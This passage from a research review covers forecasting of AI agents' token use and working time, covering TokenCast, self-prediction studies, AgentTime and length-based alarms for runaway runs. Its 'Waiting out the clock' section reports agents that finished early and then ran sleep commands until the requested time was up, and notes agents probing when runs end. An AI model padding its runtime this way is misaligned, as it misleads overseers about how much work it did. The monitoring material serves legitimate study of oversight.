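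The rule is exact arithmetic and requires no assumptions about how agents behave. It holds even if the software deletes old text, which can make g negative. The uncertainty lies in predicting n, g and b, and a small error in the predicted number of calls can cause a large error in the predicted token total. In one run on a long document, Qwen3.8-27B settled on its answer in the first call, which had 129,714 input tokens. It then failed to save the answer because the file already existed, and it used five more calls to fix this. The run used 787,465 tokens, about six times the total after the first call. TokenCast forecast 526,000 tokens at the start and raised this to 835,000 after the failed save.

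### Combining two estimates

TokenCast makes two estimates for the rest of a run. The direct estimate predicts the remaining total in one step, from features such as the words of the task, recent token counts, tool errors and the items left on the agent's to-do list. The composed estimate predicts n, g and b for the current or next segment, uses the predicted end of that segment to forecast everything after it, and combines the two predictions with the rule above.

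All these predictors use gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard method that adds up the outputs of many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. A final predictor of the same kind corrects the composed estimate, using both estimates and the gap between them. The table shows the errors for GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench, divided by the error of always guessing the median of the training runs.

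| Estimate | Task start | After each call |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Composed | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Plain average of the two | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| With the correction | 0.80 | 0.62 |

Before the run, the composed estimate is the worse of the two because it builds on a guess about the first segment. It becomes the better one once some calls have finished. The plain average gives most of the benefit, so an operator could omit the correction and lose little.

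### Level at the start, ahead later

*TokenCast* compares its forecaster with the best of four rivals for each of 96 combinations of model, task set and point in the run. At task start, TokenCast's error was on average 2.2% higher than the best rival's, and it was higher in 15 of 24 combinations. Its error was on average 1.9% lower at call start, 30.4% lower during calls and 27.8% lower after calls. During and after calls, its error was never higher than the best rival's in any combination.

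The best rival is a hard standard because an operator wouldn't know in advance which rival to use. Against self-prediction alone, TokenCast practically tied at task start, losing 13 of the 24 comparisons and averaging about 1% higher error. After calls, it won all 24, with an error about 35% lower.

The table shows GPT-5.4's results on SWE-bench, with each error also given as a share of the average number of tokens to be forecast.

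| Point | TokenCast | Self-prediction | Always the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task start | 144,000 (30%) | 152,000 (32%) | 179,000 (38%) |
| After each call | 80,000 (28%) | 126,000 (44%) | 130,000 (45%) |

TokenCast's error fell from 144,000 to 80,000 mainly because less of the run remained. As a share of what remained, the error hardly improved. Self-prediction got worse by the same measure and was barely better than a constant guess, even though the model could read the record of its own run. This agrees with the finding by Lin and colleagues that agents' estimates change during a run without reliably getting better. TokenCast's large lead after calls is therefore due in large part to the weakness of the methods it was compared with. The study doesn't include a countdown that subtracts the tokens used so far from the usual total, which would have been a harder test than the constant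 median.

At task start, however, the models did better than the results from Bai and colleagues would suggest. All six beat the median on SWE-bench, by 12 to 22%. An average bias can't be larger than the average error, so GPT-5.4's forecasts must have averaged at least 68% of actual use. The prompt's reminder about repeated input may partly explain the difference from the earlier study, but the models and agent programs also differ.

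At task start, the model could explore the repository with its tools before it answered, while TokenCast had only the description, the configuration and, where there was one, the developers' difficulty rating. The model received that rating too, but a customer with a new task wouldn't have it. Forecasts built on different information often make different mistakes, so averaging the two might be more accurate than using either alone, but *TokenCast* doesn't report that combination.

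### Ranges that hold the outcome

The models also gave ranges meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time. The researchers checked these ranges on 48 tasks that had at least eight runs per model in each agent program. At task start, 52.7% of outcomes fell inside the models' ranges, compared with 82.0% for TokenCast. After each call, the figures were 77.0% for the models and 91.2% for TokenCast.

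TokenCast's advantage comes partly from its wider ranges, which averaged 752,000 tokens at task start, compared with 354,000 for self-prediction. The study therefore also scores each forecast by the width of its range plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Lower is better, and TokenCast scored 1.55 million against 3.33 million for self-prediction. These figures imply that when an outcome fell outside the range, it did so by an average of about 315,000 tokens for self-prediction and 221,000 for TokenCast.

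The comparison isn't quite even, because TokenCast's ranges were widened using other tasks with known outcomes, while the model's ranges were scored as given. An operator could widen the model's ranges the same way, which would probably correct much of their low coverage but might make them very wide. Without that adjustment, a "90%" range that a model gives at the start of a task will probably contain the actual outcome closer to 50% of the time.

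Even TokenCast fell short of 90% at task start. It had few tasks to calibrate on, and when a task is unusual, the same range is likely to miss on most of that task's repeated runs.

### Stopping recorded runs

To test whether the forecasts could control token use, the researchers replayed 288 GPT-5.4 runs on SWE-bench under seven budgets, from 174,000 to 604,000 tokens. After each call, a controller added the tokens used so far to a forecast of how many more the run would use, and stopped the run if the sum exceeded the budget. The alternative was a fixed cap, which lets every run continue until the budget is gone.

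With TokenCast's forecasts, the controller used 21.3% fewer tokens on average, and the same share of runs finished. The saving was 34.6% at the smallest budget and 7.8% at the largest. The controller saved these tokens by stopping runs early when they would have hit the cap anyway.

The completion rates match to the decimal at all seven budgets. There were therefore no false alarms among the roughly 1,200 combinations of run and budget that would have finished, unless runs that finished slightly over budget made up for others stopped by mistake. This is possible because only errors close to the budget can cause a false alarm. It is still surprising for a forecaster whose 90% ranges miss one outcome in eleven, and the test is worth repeating on other runs.

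Self-prediction did badly here, mostly because it used so many tokens. Asking GPT-5.4 for a forecast after every call used 166,000 tokens per run. Runs used 300,000 tokens in total and only 44% finished, compared with 215,000 tokens and 60% under the fixed cap. TokenCast needed 33 milliseconds of computing per run.

The replay counts a run as complete when it reaches its recorded end, whether or not the fix works, and GPT-5.4 solved only about 36 to 41% of its SWE-bench runs. The cost per solved task, which Liang and colleagues used, is closer to what a customer cares about. The replay also ends when the controller stops a run. A real customer might then raise the budget or start again, and either would reduce the savings.

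### New tasks and new models

A forecaster trained on past runs depends on new runs resembling the old ones. The researchers tested this on LiveClawBench, a set of assistant tasks from ten application areas, by leaving one area out of the training data. In that area, TokenCast's error was 1.31 times that of self-prediction for forecasts made at the start of a call and 1.47 times for those made after a call. Training on ten tasks from the omitted area lowered these ratios to 0.86 and 0.91, and training on 20 lowered them to 0.82 and 0.85.

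Forecasting for a new model was harder. With no data from that model, the forecaster's error at call start was 1.02 times the error from predicting the model's median. With data from 20 tasks, it was 0.95 times. For forecasts made after calls, the researchers tested only the remaining output tokens, and the forecaster didn't beat the median with 20 tasks or fewer. The error also rose when the agent program changed. After calls, it was 0.96 times the median's when the forecaster had learned from a different program's runs, compared with 0.75 when it had learned from the same program's.

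Longer tasks were less of a problem for TokenCast. The researchers trained it on the SWE-bench tasks that usually needed fewer calls and tested it on the group that needed the most. Its error rose by at most 8% compared with a random split, and for predictions made after calls, it was still 27% below self-prediction's. But these tasks usually take long, so the test doesn't show how well TokenCast predicts unusually long runs on ordinary tasks.

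Self-prediction needs no past runs, so it is most useful in a new setting. Based on the LiveClawBench figures, an operator could rely on it for about the first ten tasks and then switch to a forecaster trained on past runs.

### Does the model know something an outsider doesn't?

A person can tell they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while anyone else has to look for signs. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to explain privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that others don't have. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes testing for it in language models by checking whether a model judges its own state better than another model with the same external information.

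The tie at task start doesn't pass this test, because the model had read the repository and TokenCast hadn't. Another model might have done as well after reading the same files. *TokenCast* includes a slightly better comparison, between two other predictors tested on Qwen and Llama. The entropy-guided predictor from Xie and colleagues read the agent model's own hidden states, while the other used only the text, encoded by a small separate model. At task start, the text-only predictor had the lower error in six of eight cases. Access to the hidden states therefore brought no obvious advantage, although the two predictors also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that access.

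Most direct tests concern a model's answers and behaviour rather than its effort. The best-known evidence for privileged access comes from *Looking Inward* (2024), which trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, then trained other models to predict the same behaviour from the same kind of data. Every model predicted itself better than the others predicted it. But *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites later work with a simpler explanation: models predict similar models well, and each model is most similar to itself.

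A model loses most of its advantage in predicting itself when the task is to predict whether its answer will be right. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, which exam questions each of them would get right. The two models were about equally good at predicting Llama's results, and about equally good at predicting Qwen's. Training on more models' past answers helped more than having a model predict itself. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the past answers of eight models was 2.2 points more accurate than separate predictors each trained on one model's answers.

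Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that such tests can hide real self-knowledge, because models mostly get the same questions right. They trained probes on the hidden states of three models and compared them on questions where the models differed. A probe on a model's own states beat probes on the other models by about 5% on factual questions, but had no advantage on mathematics. That pattern makes sense if the model's private knowledge is about whether it remembers a fact. For a coding agent, this might include whether it remembers a library or the original fix, in which case it would need to explore less.

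The remaining evidence, on balance, suggests that models have no large advantage in predicting themselves. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted their own behaviour from a record of their past behaviour, but another model given the same record did better, with an average correlation of 0.28 against 0.19. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) found an advantage of roughly one point when models predicted which considerations would decide their own forecasts. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no consistent advantage. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that, in all five model families tested, a model's explanations of its answers helped to predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations did. Explaining an answer already given is still quite different from forecasting a long run.

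An agent may know more about a run once it is over. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), a newer model watched an agent search the web and estimated whether it would fail. Halfway through, the observer's estimates had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. By the end, the agent's AUROC was 0.93 and the observer's was 0.81. But even after a run, an agent's estimates can depend on outside cues. In *AgentTime*, agents' estimates of the time they had spent were about two to five times less accurate without timestamps and similar clues.

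A model may have little privileged knowledge of its effort in particular, because the number of tokens a run takes depends partly on its habits, such as how often it reopens files or repeats a test. A forecaster can learn about these habits from a few dozen recorded runs. The model starts each run with no memory of earlier ones, so it has information about its habits only if training provided it.

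TokenCast's recorded runs would allow a direct test. Each of the six models could explore the same repositories and forecast the token use of all six. A model with privileged knowledge should forecast its own runs better than the other models forecast them. This would have to be true of both models in any pair, since otherwise one may just be the better forecaster.

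## Estimating working time in minutes

Someone waiting for an agent, or software that schedules several agents, needs a forecast in minutes. A model has less information about time than about tokens, because the text it receives doesn't show how much time has passed. It also can't tell from the prompt how fast the server and tools will run. An agent can usually check a clock while it works, but it still has to estimate how much work is left.

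### Estimates for tasks that take seconds

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) asked four models how long they would take on each of 68 tasks, then timed them. The tasks ranged from writing a "hello world" program to building a regular-expression engine, and most responses took between 1 and 90 seconds. The median ratio of estimated to actual time was 6.11 for GPT-5 and 3.60 for GPT-4o. Their estimates rose somewhat with the actual times (correlations of 0.55 and 0.35, respectively).

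The paper's headline figure, an overestimate of four to seven times, applies only to these two OpenAI models. For the other two, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, the median ratios of estimated to actual time were 0.55 and 0.78. Their estimates were usually too low and did not correlate significantly with the actual times.

A model that gets the scale wrong might still identify which of two tasks takes longer. With randomly chosen pairs, the models were right almost every time, because one task often took two to four times as long as the other. Garikaparthi then selected 26 harder pairs, including 11 in which the task that looks harder took less time. For example, a hard game-theory problem took 19.3 seconds, while a technical document of medium difficulty took 26.7. GPT-5 was right on only 2 of these 11 pairs, and random guessing would get 2 or fewer right only 3.3% of the time.

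Garikaparthi concludes that GPT-5 judges duration by how difficult a task looks, which is plausible, but the evidence is weak. If all four models had been guessing, there would have been a 12% chance that at least one scored 2 or lower. In four of the 11 pairs, the two times differ by less than 10%, so the right answer is nearly arbitrary. Simple rules of thumb also worked well on the random pairs, and these 11 pairs were chosen to make such a rule fail.

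Qwen3-8B seems to have allowed for much of the time that reasoning adds. In its thinking mode, it wrote three to five times as many tokens, and its median ratio of estimated to actual time fell from 0.78 to 0.59. Garikaparthi takes this drop as a sign that the model ignores its own reasoning. But if the responses took three to five times as long and the ratio fell by only a quarter, the typical estimate must have risen roughly two- to fourfold.

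Garikaparthi also tried six agent tasks. GPT-5 finished them in 41 to 75 seconds, and its estimates were 6 to 26 times too high. Four of GPT-4o's runs lasted between 609 and 616 seconds, which looks like a ten-minute cutoff, and three of its four estimates for those runs were too low. The samples are tiny and developers have since replaced both models, but the results suggest that models overestimate mainly on short tasks.

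### Forecasts for longer work

*AgentTime*, which Michael Ofengenden and Maksym Andriushchenko published in October 2026, covers much longer work and newer models. Its 222 tasks come from 18 benchmarks and range from single exam questions to training another language model. The main experiments use three agents at maximum reasoning effort. Claude Fable 5.1 runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra run in Codex, OpenAI's agent program. Each agent forecast its working time from the task description, then did the task in a separate session with no time limit.

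| Agent | Median forecast | Median working time | Forecasts too high | Typical miss | Bias | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | 2.6× | 1.3× | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | 2.9× | 1.4× | 1.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | 3.8× | 3× | 0.89 |

The typical miss treats overestimates and underestimates alike, while the bias is the geometric mean of forecast divided by working time. With a typical miss of a factor of 2.6, a task forecast to take 15 minutes could easily take 6 minutes or 39. Chance variation between runs probably explains little of this miss. If working time varied between repeated runs as much as cost did in Smékal's tests, a perfect forecaster would miss by a factor of about 1.26. Each agent did each task only once, so the actual figure is unknown.

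Sol's forecasts are the easiest to correct. Dividing them by three would remove the bias, and if the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the typical miss would fall from 3.8 to about 2.6. A similar correction would barely help Fable or Astra, whose errors go in both directions. After correction, all three agents would be about equally accurate, with typical misses between 2.5 and 2.8.

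The median forecast is 15 minutes for all three agents, although Sol usually finishes in less than half the time Fable takes. The forecasts seem to reflect the task more than how each agent works. This is consistent with there being only weak evidence that models have privileged knowledge of their own effort.

### How the mix of tasks changes the slope

A slope near 1 means that forecasts grow in proportion to working time. In an earlier study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found much lower slopes, 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.19 for GPT-5.5. They used tasks from ProgramBench, in which an agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and must write a new program that behaves the same way. Claude Opus 4.8 forecast 99 minutes on average and GPT-5.5 forecast 72, and neither changed its forecast much from task to task.

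Opus gave the same estimate for nearly every task, and it happened to be close to the 85 minutes that Opus worked on average. This made Opus look well calibrated, with 64% of its forecasts within a factor of 1.5 of the actual time, compared with 1% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 worked for only 17.5 minutes on average. On runs that Opus finished in under 25 minutes, its forecasts were as far off as GPT-5.5's.

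The mix of tasks can account for much of the difference between these slopes and the later ones. Suppose a forecaster recognizes what kind of task it has been given, but nothing more. There are three equally common kinds, which typically take 1, 10 and 100 minutes. Within each kind, half the tasks take half the typical time and the other half take double. The forecaster always gives the typical time for the kind. Within any one kind, its forecasts are all the same, so the slope is 0. Over all the tasks together, using base-10 logarithms,

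slope = (variance between kinds) / (variance between kinds + variance within kinds) = 0.667 / (0.667 + 0.091) = 0.88

This is almost the same as the slope for Fable and Sol on the full set of 222 tasks. They could therefore have gotten their result by telling exam questions from programming projects, without being able to tell which projects are quick and which are slow. Ruling this out would require calculating the slope separately within each benchmark, which *AgentTime* does not do for its forecasts.

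The ProgramBench study also used older models, which gave each forecast as the first line of the run, so the number could have influenced how long they worked. A follow-up on ProgramBench had Opus 5 and Sol forecast in separate sessions. Sol stopped after about 30 minutes on most tasks, which left little variation to forecast. Letting the agents read the documentation or try out the program first didn't consistently make the forecasts more accurate, and it led Sol to forecast longer times.

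### Working for a requested time

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also tested duration-following, the ability to work for as long as the user asks. They told the agents to work on each task for a full period, such as 20 minutes. Each agent did each task in three fresh sessions, each with a different requested time. The longest requested time was typically 16 times the shortest.

| Agent | Within 5% of the request | Too early | Too late | Typical miss | Increase in working time for a 16-fold longer request |
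|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18× | 12.1× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77× | 5.0× |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86× | 1.9× |

Fable had the most accurate forecasts but was the worst at keeping to a requested working time. Astra's typical miss was 2.9 for forecasts and only 1.18 for requests. An agent can be good at one task and bad at the other because they require different information. An agent only has to check a clock and decide when to stop to follow a request. A clock doesn't help with forecasting, because the agent has to estimate how much work the task involves before doing it.

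Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of the time requested. It therefore ran over on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. The requested time had much more effect on open-ended work, such as improving a program's score, where there is always more to do.

Fable also tended to think before checking the clock and to count time only from that first check. In one run in Codex, when asked to take 75 seconds, it thought about a chemistry question for ten minutes, checked the clock to pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes. An agent can't check a clock during a stretch of reasoning, so one long stretch can use up a short allowance before the agent first sees the time.

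The difference between Fable and Astra comes mostly from the models. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran each model in the other's agent program on 34 tasks and measured how working time rose with the requested time, again as a log-log slope. Switching programs changed the slope by about 0.15, while the two models' slopes differed by about 0.7. They suggest that practice at following time instructions during reinforcement learning could produce this ability, but they haven't tested the idea.

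### Waiting out the clock

An agent can end a run on time without working the whole time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of 49 of Astra's on-time runs on agent tasks. In 11, Astra was still working near the end, meaning that the result changed in the last fifth of the run or a necessary job was still running. In 24, it was re-checking earlier work. In the other 14, it appeared to have finished and then ran a sleep command until the time was up. Sol did the same in 3 of 13 on-time runs.

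Those 14 runs are 9% of the 158 Astra runs that could be classified from their transcripts, including runs on exam questions. The count covers only explicit sleep commands, so it may miss other ways of passing the time. For example, Fable had the answer to one science question about 20 seconds into a 75-second request, then kept checking the clock until the time had passed.

Sleeping after finishing a task isn't necessarily a fault, though the agent was told to work for the full period. Agents often had little to gain from working longer. On 62 to 64% of tasks, depending on the agent, the score was the same whether the agent was asked to work for the shortest time or the longest, and it was higher for the longest on only 23 to 25%. Some gains were large. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

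A run that ends on time gives an overseer little evidence of how much work the agent did. An agent's control over its running time could also become a safety concern in itself, as there is already evidence of agents probing when their runs will end.

### Estimating the time after a run

Estimating how long a finished run took should be easier than forecasting it, because the work is there to read. *AgentTime* tested this on 23 tasks: 10 graduate-level science questions, 10 attempts to reproduce published research and 3 tasks in a command-line terminal. Each agent gave two estimates for each of its own runs under five conditions:

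- with its usual tools and a tool that reports the elapsed time
- with its usual tools only
- with the session but no tools
- with a copy of the transcript and no tools
- with a copy that had no timestamps or other explicit signs of time

The elapsed-time tool made the estimates almost exact, and accuracy changed little over the next three conditions. Agents didn't need a clock because their transcripts were full of times, such as the duration of a test or the date on a new file. When the researchers removed these cues, Sol's typical miss rose from 1.07 to 5.38, while Fable's and Astra's rose to about 2.6. Astra at first declined to give a number in 29 of 46 cases, so the researchers asked again for its best estimate.

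The missing time cues may not explain the whole increase, because the last condition also removed the model's encrypted reasoning. Reasoning takes up most of the run on a science question, so without it the transcript contains little more than a question and a short answer. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from these questions. Excluding them, the typical misses were 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. Testing a transcript with only the times removed would separate the two effects.

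An agent can also get a rough idea of elapsed time from the length of the transcript. In an earlier study of 200 runs each in Claude Code and Codex, the number of visible events had a correlation with running time of 0.91 in Claude Code and 0.52 in Codex. The agents' own estimates had correlations of 0.86 and 0.48, so counting events ranked the runs slightly better than the agents did.

Models seem to associate longer text with longer writing time. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) gave six open models two responses of very different lengths and asked which had taken longer to generate. The prompt stated that the same model had written both at a constant speed. The models were right 67 to 92% of the time, and 93 to 100% when the prompt also gave the token counts.

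This test requires only a comparison, so it doesn't show that a model can convert tokens into minutes. Models often get that conversion wrong without timestamps. In Garikaparthi's experiments, GPT-4o finished tasks in 8 seconds and then estimated that they had taken 42.

### Too few tokens but too many minutes

The overestimates in minutes seem to conflict with the token studies, in which agents mostly forecast too little. The two can fit together, because tokens and minutes measure different things:

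time ≈ output tokens / writing speed + time spent on tools

Most of the tokens in an agent's run are input that the model has read before, and these add little time. An agent can therefore underestimate its input by millions of tokens without badly underestimating how many minutes the run will take. Output tokens matter far more because the model writes them one at a time.

Suppose an agent forecasts 20,000 output tokens and 15 minutes, then writes 30,000 tokens in 10 minutes. Its token forecast was too low and its time forecast too high. Ignoring time spent running tools, the forecasts imply a speed of about 22 tokens per second, while the actual speed was 50. The agent could make both errors in the same run if it assumes that it writes at less than half its real speed. Testing this would require asking the same agent for both forecasts of the same run, which neither AgentTime nor the token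 studies did.

The way the studies summarize their errors could also exaggerate the conflict. For example, if three tasks take 2, 5 and 120 minutes and the forecasts are 6, 10 and 60, the average forecast is 25 minutes and the average working time is 42, so the forecasts look 40% too low. But the ratios of forecast to working time are 3, 2 and 0.5, and their geometric mean is 1.44, so the forecasts look 44% too high. The results differ because long tasks dominate the ordinary average, while the geometric mean that *AgentTime* uses counts every task equally.

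This can't be the full explanation, because Bai and colleagues found that most individual token forecasts were also too low. The choice of tasks may also contribute, since Bai and colleagues used only multi-step software repairs, while AgentTime includes many exam questions. In an earlier AgentTime study with Fable 5 and Sol, the overestimates were smallest on the longest tasks. The results might therefore conflict much less if both sets covered only long coding tasks.

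### Where the overestimates could come from

One common explanation is that models learned durations from people. A post on Martin Monperrus's website, *coding agents sense of time*, describes an agent that estimates that a feature will take three to four weeks and then finishes it in eleven minutes. The post argues that the training data consists of estimates by and about human programmers, and that the model repeats them without converting them to its own speed. This is an anecdote, but Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested part of the idea.

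In about 4,100 fresh sessions, Fable 5 and Sol were asked how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Fable's estimates for the human were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the estimates by only around 10%, so sensitivity to wording alone doesn't explain the gap. For rewriting LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the Lua programming language, Fable estimated 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 minutes for a person.

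These agents therefore don't simply quote human durations as their own. They could still start from a human duration and adjust it too little. If Sol's estimate for itself is a third of its human estimate but still three times too high, Sol would have to work about nine times as fast as the person it imagines. That isn't far-fetched. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, states in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. (METR's "time horizons" are themselves human working times, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours.)

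The adjustment also grows with the length of the task. Neither agent expected to be faster than a person on short tasks, but both expected to be about ten times as fast on the longest ones. Too little adjustment on short tasks would explain why the overestimates are largest there. Testing this properly would require measured human times for the same tasks, since the human times here are the models' own guesses.

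The alternative explanation that agents forget how often they reread their context doesn't fully account even for the low token forecasts that Bai and colleagues and Lin and colleagues found. For time, it would produce an error in the wrong direction. An agent that overlooked its growing context would expect to finish too soon, because a longer context can slow generation. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of recorded coding sessions, found that Codex's median speed fell from about 43 tokens per second with a short context to about 29 with a context of 185,000 tokens.

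The remaining possible explanation is that agents don't know how fast they run. In *TraceLab*, the median step ran at 46.8 tokens per second for Claude and 33.9 for Codex, including the wait for the first token, and speeds varied widely between steps at every context length. Providers also offer some models in faster and slower modes, as Garikaparthi points out, so training can't teach a model one correct conversion from tokens to minutes. Not knowing the speed would make forecasts inaccurate, but they would be consistently too high only if the agent also assumed a speed that was too slow.

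Nobody has tested this directly. In the closest experiment, Garikaparthi told GPT-5 how far off it had been on one task. Its average overestimate fell from 13.2 times on five tasks to 2.3 times on five others, but the tasks differed, so the feedback may not have caused the improvement. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko propose testing whether agents forecast better when they know their speed, and what happens on much faster hardware. If an agent keeps assuming the old speed, doubling the real speed should nearly double its overestimate on tasks where writing takes most of the time.

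## Using forecasts to flag runaway or unusual runs

Someone who oversees thousands of agent runs can't read them all, so even a rough forecast would help if it picked out the unusual ones. If a task is forecast to take about 300,000 tokens and the agent has used a million, something may be wrong. The run may be a runaway, which keeps using tokens without getting closer to an answer, or it may be a reasonable attempt at a problem that turned out to be hard.

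### From a forecast to an alarm

An alarm can use the upper end of a forecast range as its threshold. Suppose a forecaster gives a task a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000 tokens. After every call, the software compares the total tokens used so far with 600,000. If the range is well calibrated and outcomes miss it equally often on each side, about 5% of normal runs will pass the upper end.

The response can depend on how many tokens the run has used. At 600,000, the software might send a warning while the agent keeps working. At 900,000, it might pause the run and save its state, so that a false alarm only delays the work. At two million, it might stop the run and lose any unfinished work. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, likewise describes monitoring that triggers either automated safeguards or human review.

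An operator can also set a hard cap on tokens, which needs no forecast. But the cap has to leave room for the largest legitimate job. With a cap of five million tokens, a task that should take 200,000 can reach 25 times its expected length before the cap stops it. If the model can see its budget, as with Anthropic's task budgets and their running countdown, the agent may wrap up early to fit. The token count then reflects the budget as much as the task, which makes it less useful for flagging unusual runs.

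A forecaster can update its estimate during a run. The table compares two invented runs, one ordinary and one stuck, that had the same forecast after 100,000 tokens.

| Tokens used | Ordinary run: still to come | Ordinary run: projected total | Stuck run: still to come | Stuck run: projected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 |
| 200,000 | 110,000 | 310,000 | 210,000 | 410,000 |
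| 300,000 | 20,000 | 320,000 | 220,000 | 520,000 |

An alarm that uses only the latest forecast may never fire on a stuck run, because each update raises the limit. The software should therefore also keep the original range and treat a projected total that keeps growing as a warning in itself.

A growing projection doesn't prove that a run is a runaway, though. Zheng and colleagues argued that the chance of a response exceeding n tokens falls roughly as 1/n^α. If agent runs have the same kind of tail and α is above 1, a run that has reached n tokens in the tail has n/(α − 1) left on average. With α = 2, a run at 300,000 tokens has another 300,000 to go on average, and a run at 600,000 has another 600,000, so even a well-calibrated forecaster would keep raising its estimate as the run continued.

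Frequent updates also create more chances for a false alarm. If each of 20 checks has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, about 18% of normal runs will set off at least one false alarm. An operator should therefore measure the false-alarm rate over whole runs rather than single checks.

### Most alarms will be false

Suppose 20 out of 10,000 runs are runaways, and an alarm catches 80% of them but also fires on 5% of normal runs. It would raise 16 true alarms and 499 false ones (5% of 9,980), so only about 3% of the alarms would be true. At five minutes per alarm, a reviewer would spend about 43 hours to find 16 runaways, and the alarm would miss the other four.

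Stopping flagged runs automatically would be worse, because it would end 31 good runs for every runaway. If each good run had used 600,000 tokens and had to start again, automatic stopping would save tokens only if each runaway would otherwise have used more than another 18.6 million.

The table shows how the result changes with the alarm's accuracy.

| Normal runs that set off the alarm | Runaways caught | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
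|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 499 | 16 | 3% |
| 1% | 80% | 100 | 16 | 14% |
| 0.16% | 80% | 16 | 16 | 50% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.16% is a 31-fold reduction. If the tail has α = 2, the threshold must rise by a factor of √31, or about 5.6, from 600,000 tokens to about 3.4 million. Each runaway could then waste about 3.4 million tokens before anyone noticed, and the alarm would probably catch fewer of them.

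The figure of 20 runaways is invented, and the true rate will vary with the task. Shi and colleagues mention one runaway response among the 60,000 in their chat data. An agent with an impossible task is much more likely to become a runaway. The original alarm would be a good one if 2,000 of the 10,000 runs were runaways, because it would give 1,600 true alarms and 400 false ones.

Where runaways are rare, it is better to use length as a quick filter, then apply a different test to the flagged runs. If that test cleared 90% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real runaways, the reviewer would have about 50 false alarms and 14 runaways to check. This works only if the second test measures something other than length, since otherwise it would repeat the filter's mistakes.

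### When the range is too narrow

These calculations assume that only 5% of normal runs exceed the upper end of the range. In *TokenCast*, the 90% ranges that models gave at the start of a task contained just 52.7% of outcomes. If the misses were split evenly between high and low, about 24% of normal runs would exceed the range, causing about 2,360 false alarms in 10,000 runs. If all the misses were high, there would be about 4,720. The second figure may be closer, because Bai and colleagues found that models mostly forecast too few tokens. Even if the alarm caught all 20 runaways, fewer than 1% of alarms would be correct, and most operators would soon turn it off.

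An operator with records of past runs can correct the upper end of the forecasts. With 99 normal runs, the software divides each run's actual tokens by the upper end of its forecast, then multiplies future upper ends by the 95th smallest of these ratios. If that ratio is 2.4, an upper end of 500,000 tokens becomes 1.2 million. A new run of the same kind then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding its corrected upper end.

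A lower false-alarm rate requires more earlier runs. The next run has a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding the highest ratio among 99 earlier runs, so 99 runs can't support a rate below 1%. A rate of 0.16% requires at least 624 runs.

The records also have to include long but legitimate runs. An operator who drops every run that hit a token limit, as Merzouk and colleagues did when they trained their probes, will set the threshold too low. But leaving runaways in the records will set it too high, so someone has to read the long runs and decide which are runaways.

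### Telling a loop from hard work

Software can detect some warning signs without a length forecast. The simplest is repetition, which it can find by counting how often the same phrase or tool call recurs. But counting detects a loop only after it has begun, and it misses an argument repeated in different words. Some repetition is also useful, as when a coding agent reopens a file to check an edit.

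In *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to recognize a runaway run before it starts repeating itself. They sort finished runs into four states, based partly on how many times the model goes back to verify, revise or restart an earlier step. The labels don't depend on whether the answer is right.

| State | Going back to earlier steps | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | Never | A definite answer |
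| Effective reflection | One to five times, with progress | A definite answer |
| Excessive reflection | More than five times, with little new | Often no answer, but some runs finish |
| Persistent looping | The same words keep recurring | The token limit |

In one example of the third kind of behaviour, a model correctly worked out that a bag of sweets weighed 2,600 grams, but the question implied a different weight. The model kept suggesting typos that might explain the difference and rechecking its arithmetic. It finished after 2,583 tokens, so a token limit wouldn't have caught the behaviour.

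The method, called RADAR, looks at attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes when the model computes the next one. One measurement is the share of attention that goes to the prompt rather than to the text the model has written. (The formula printed for this share adds up attention to the written text instead, but some of the reported values are possible only if it means the prompt.)

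The other measurement compares how the model spreads its attention over tokens that occur in both places. For each shared token v, let p_v be its share of the attention to the prompt and g_v its share of the attention to the response. Then

similarity = 1 − ½ · Σ |p_v − g_v|

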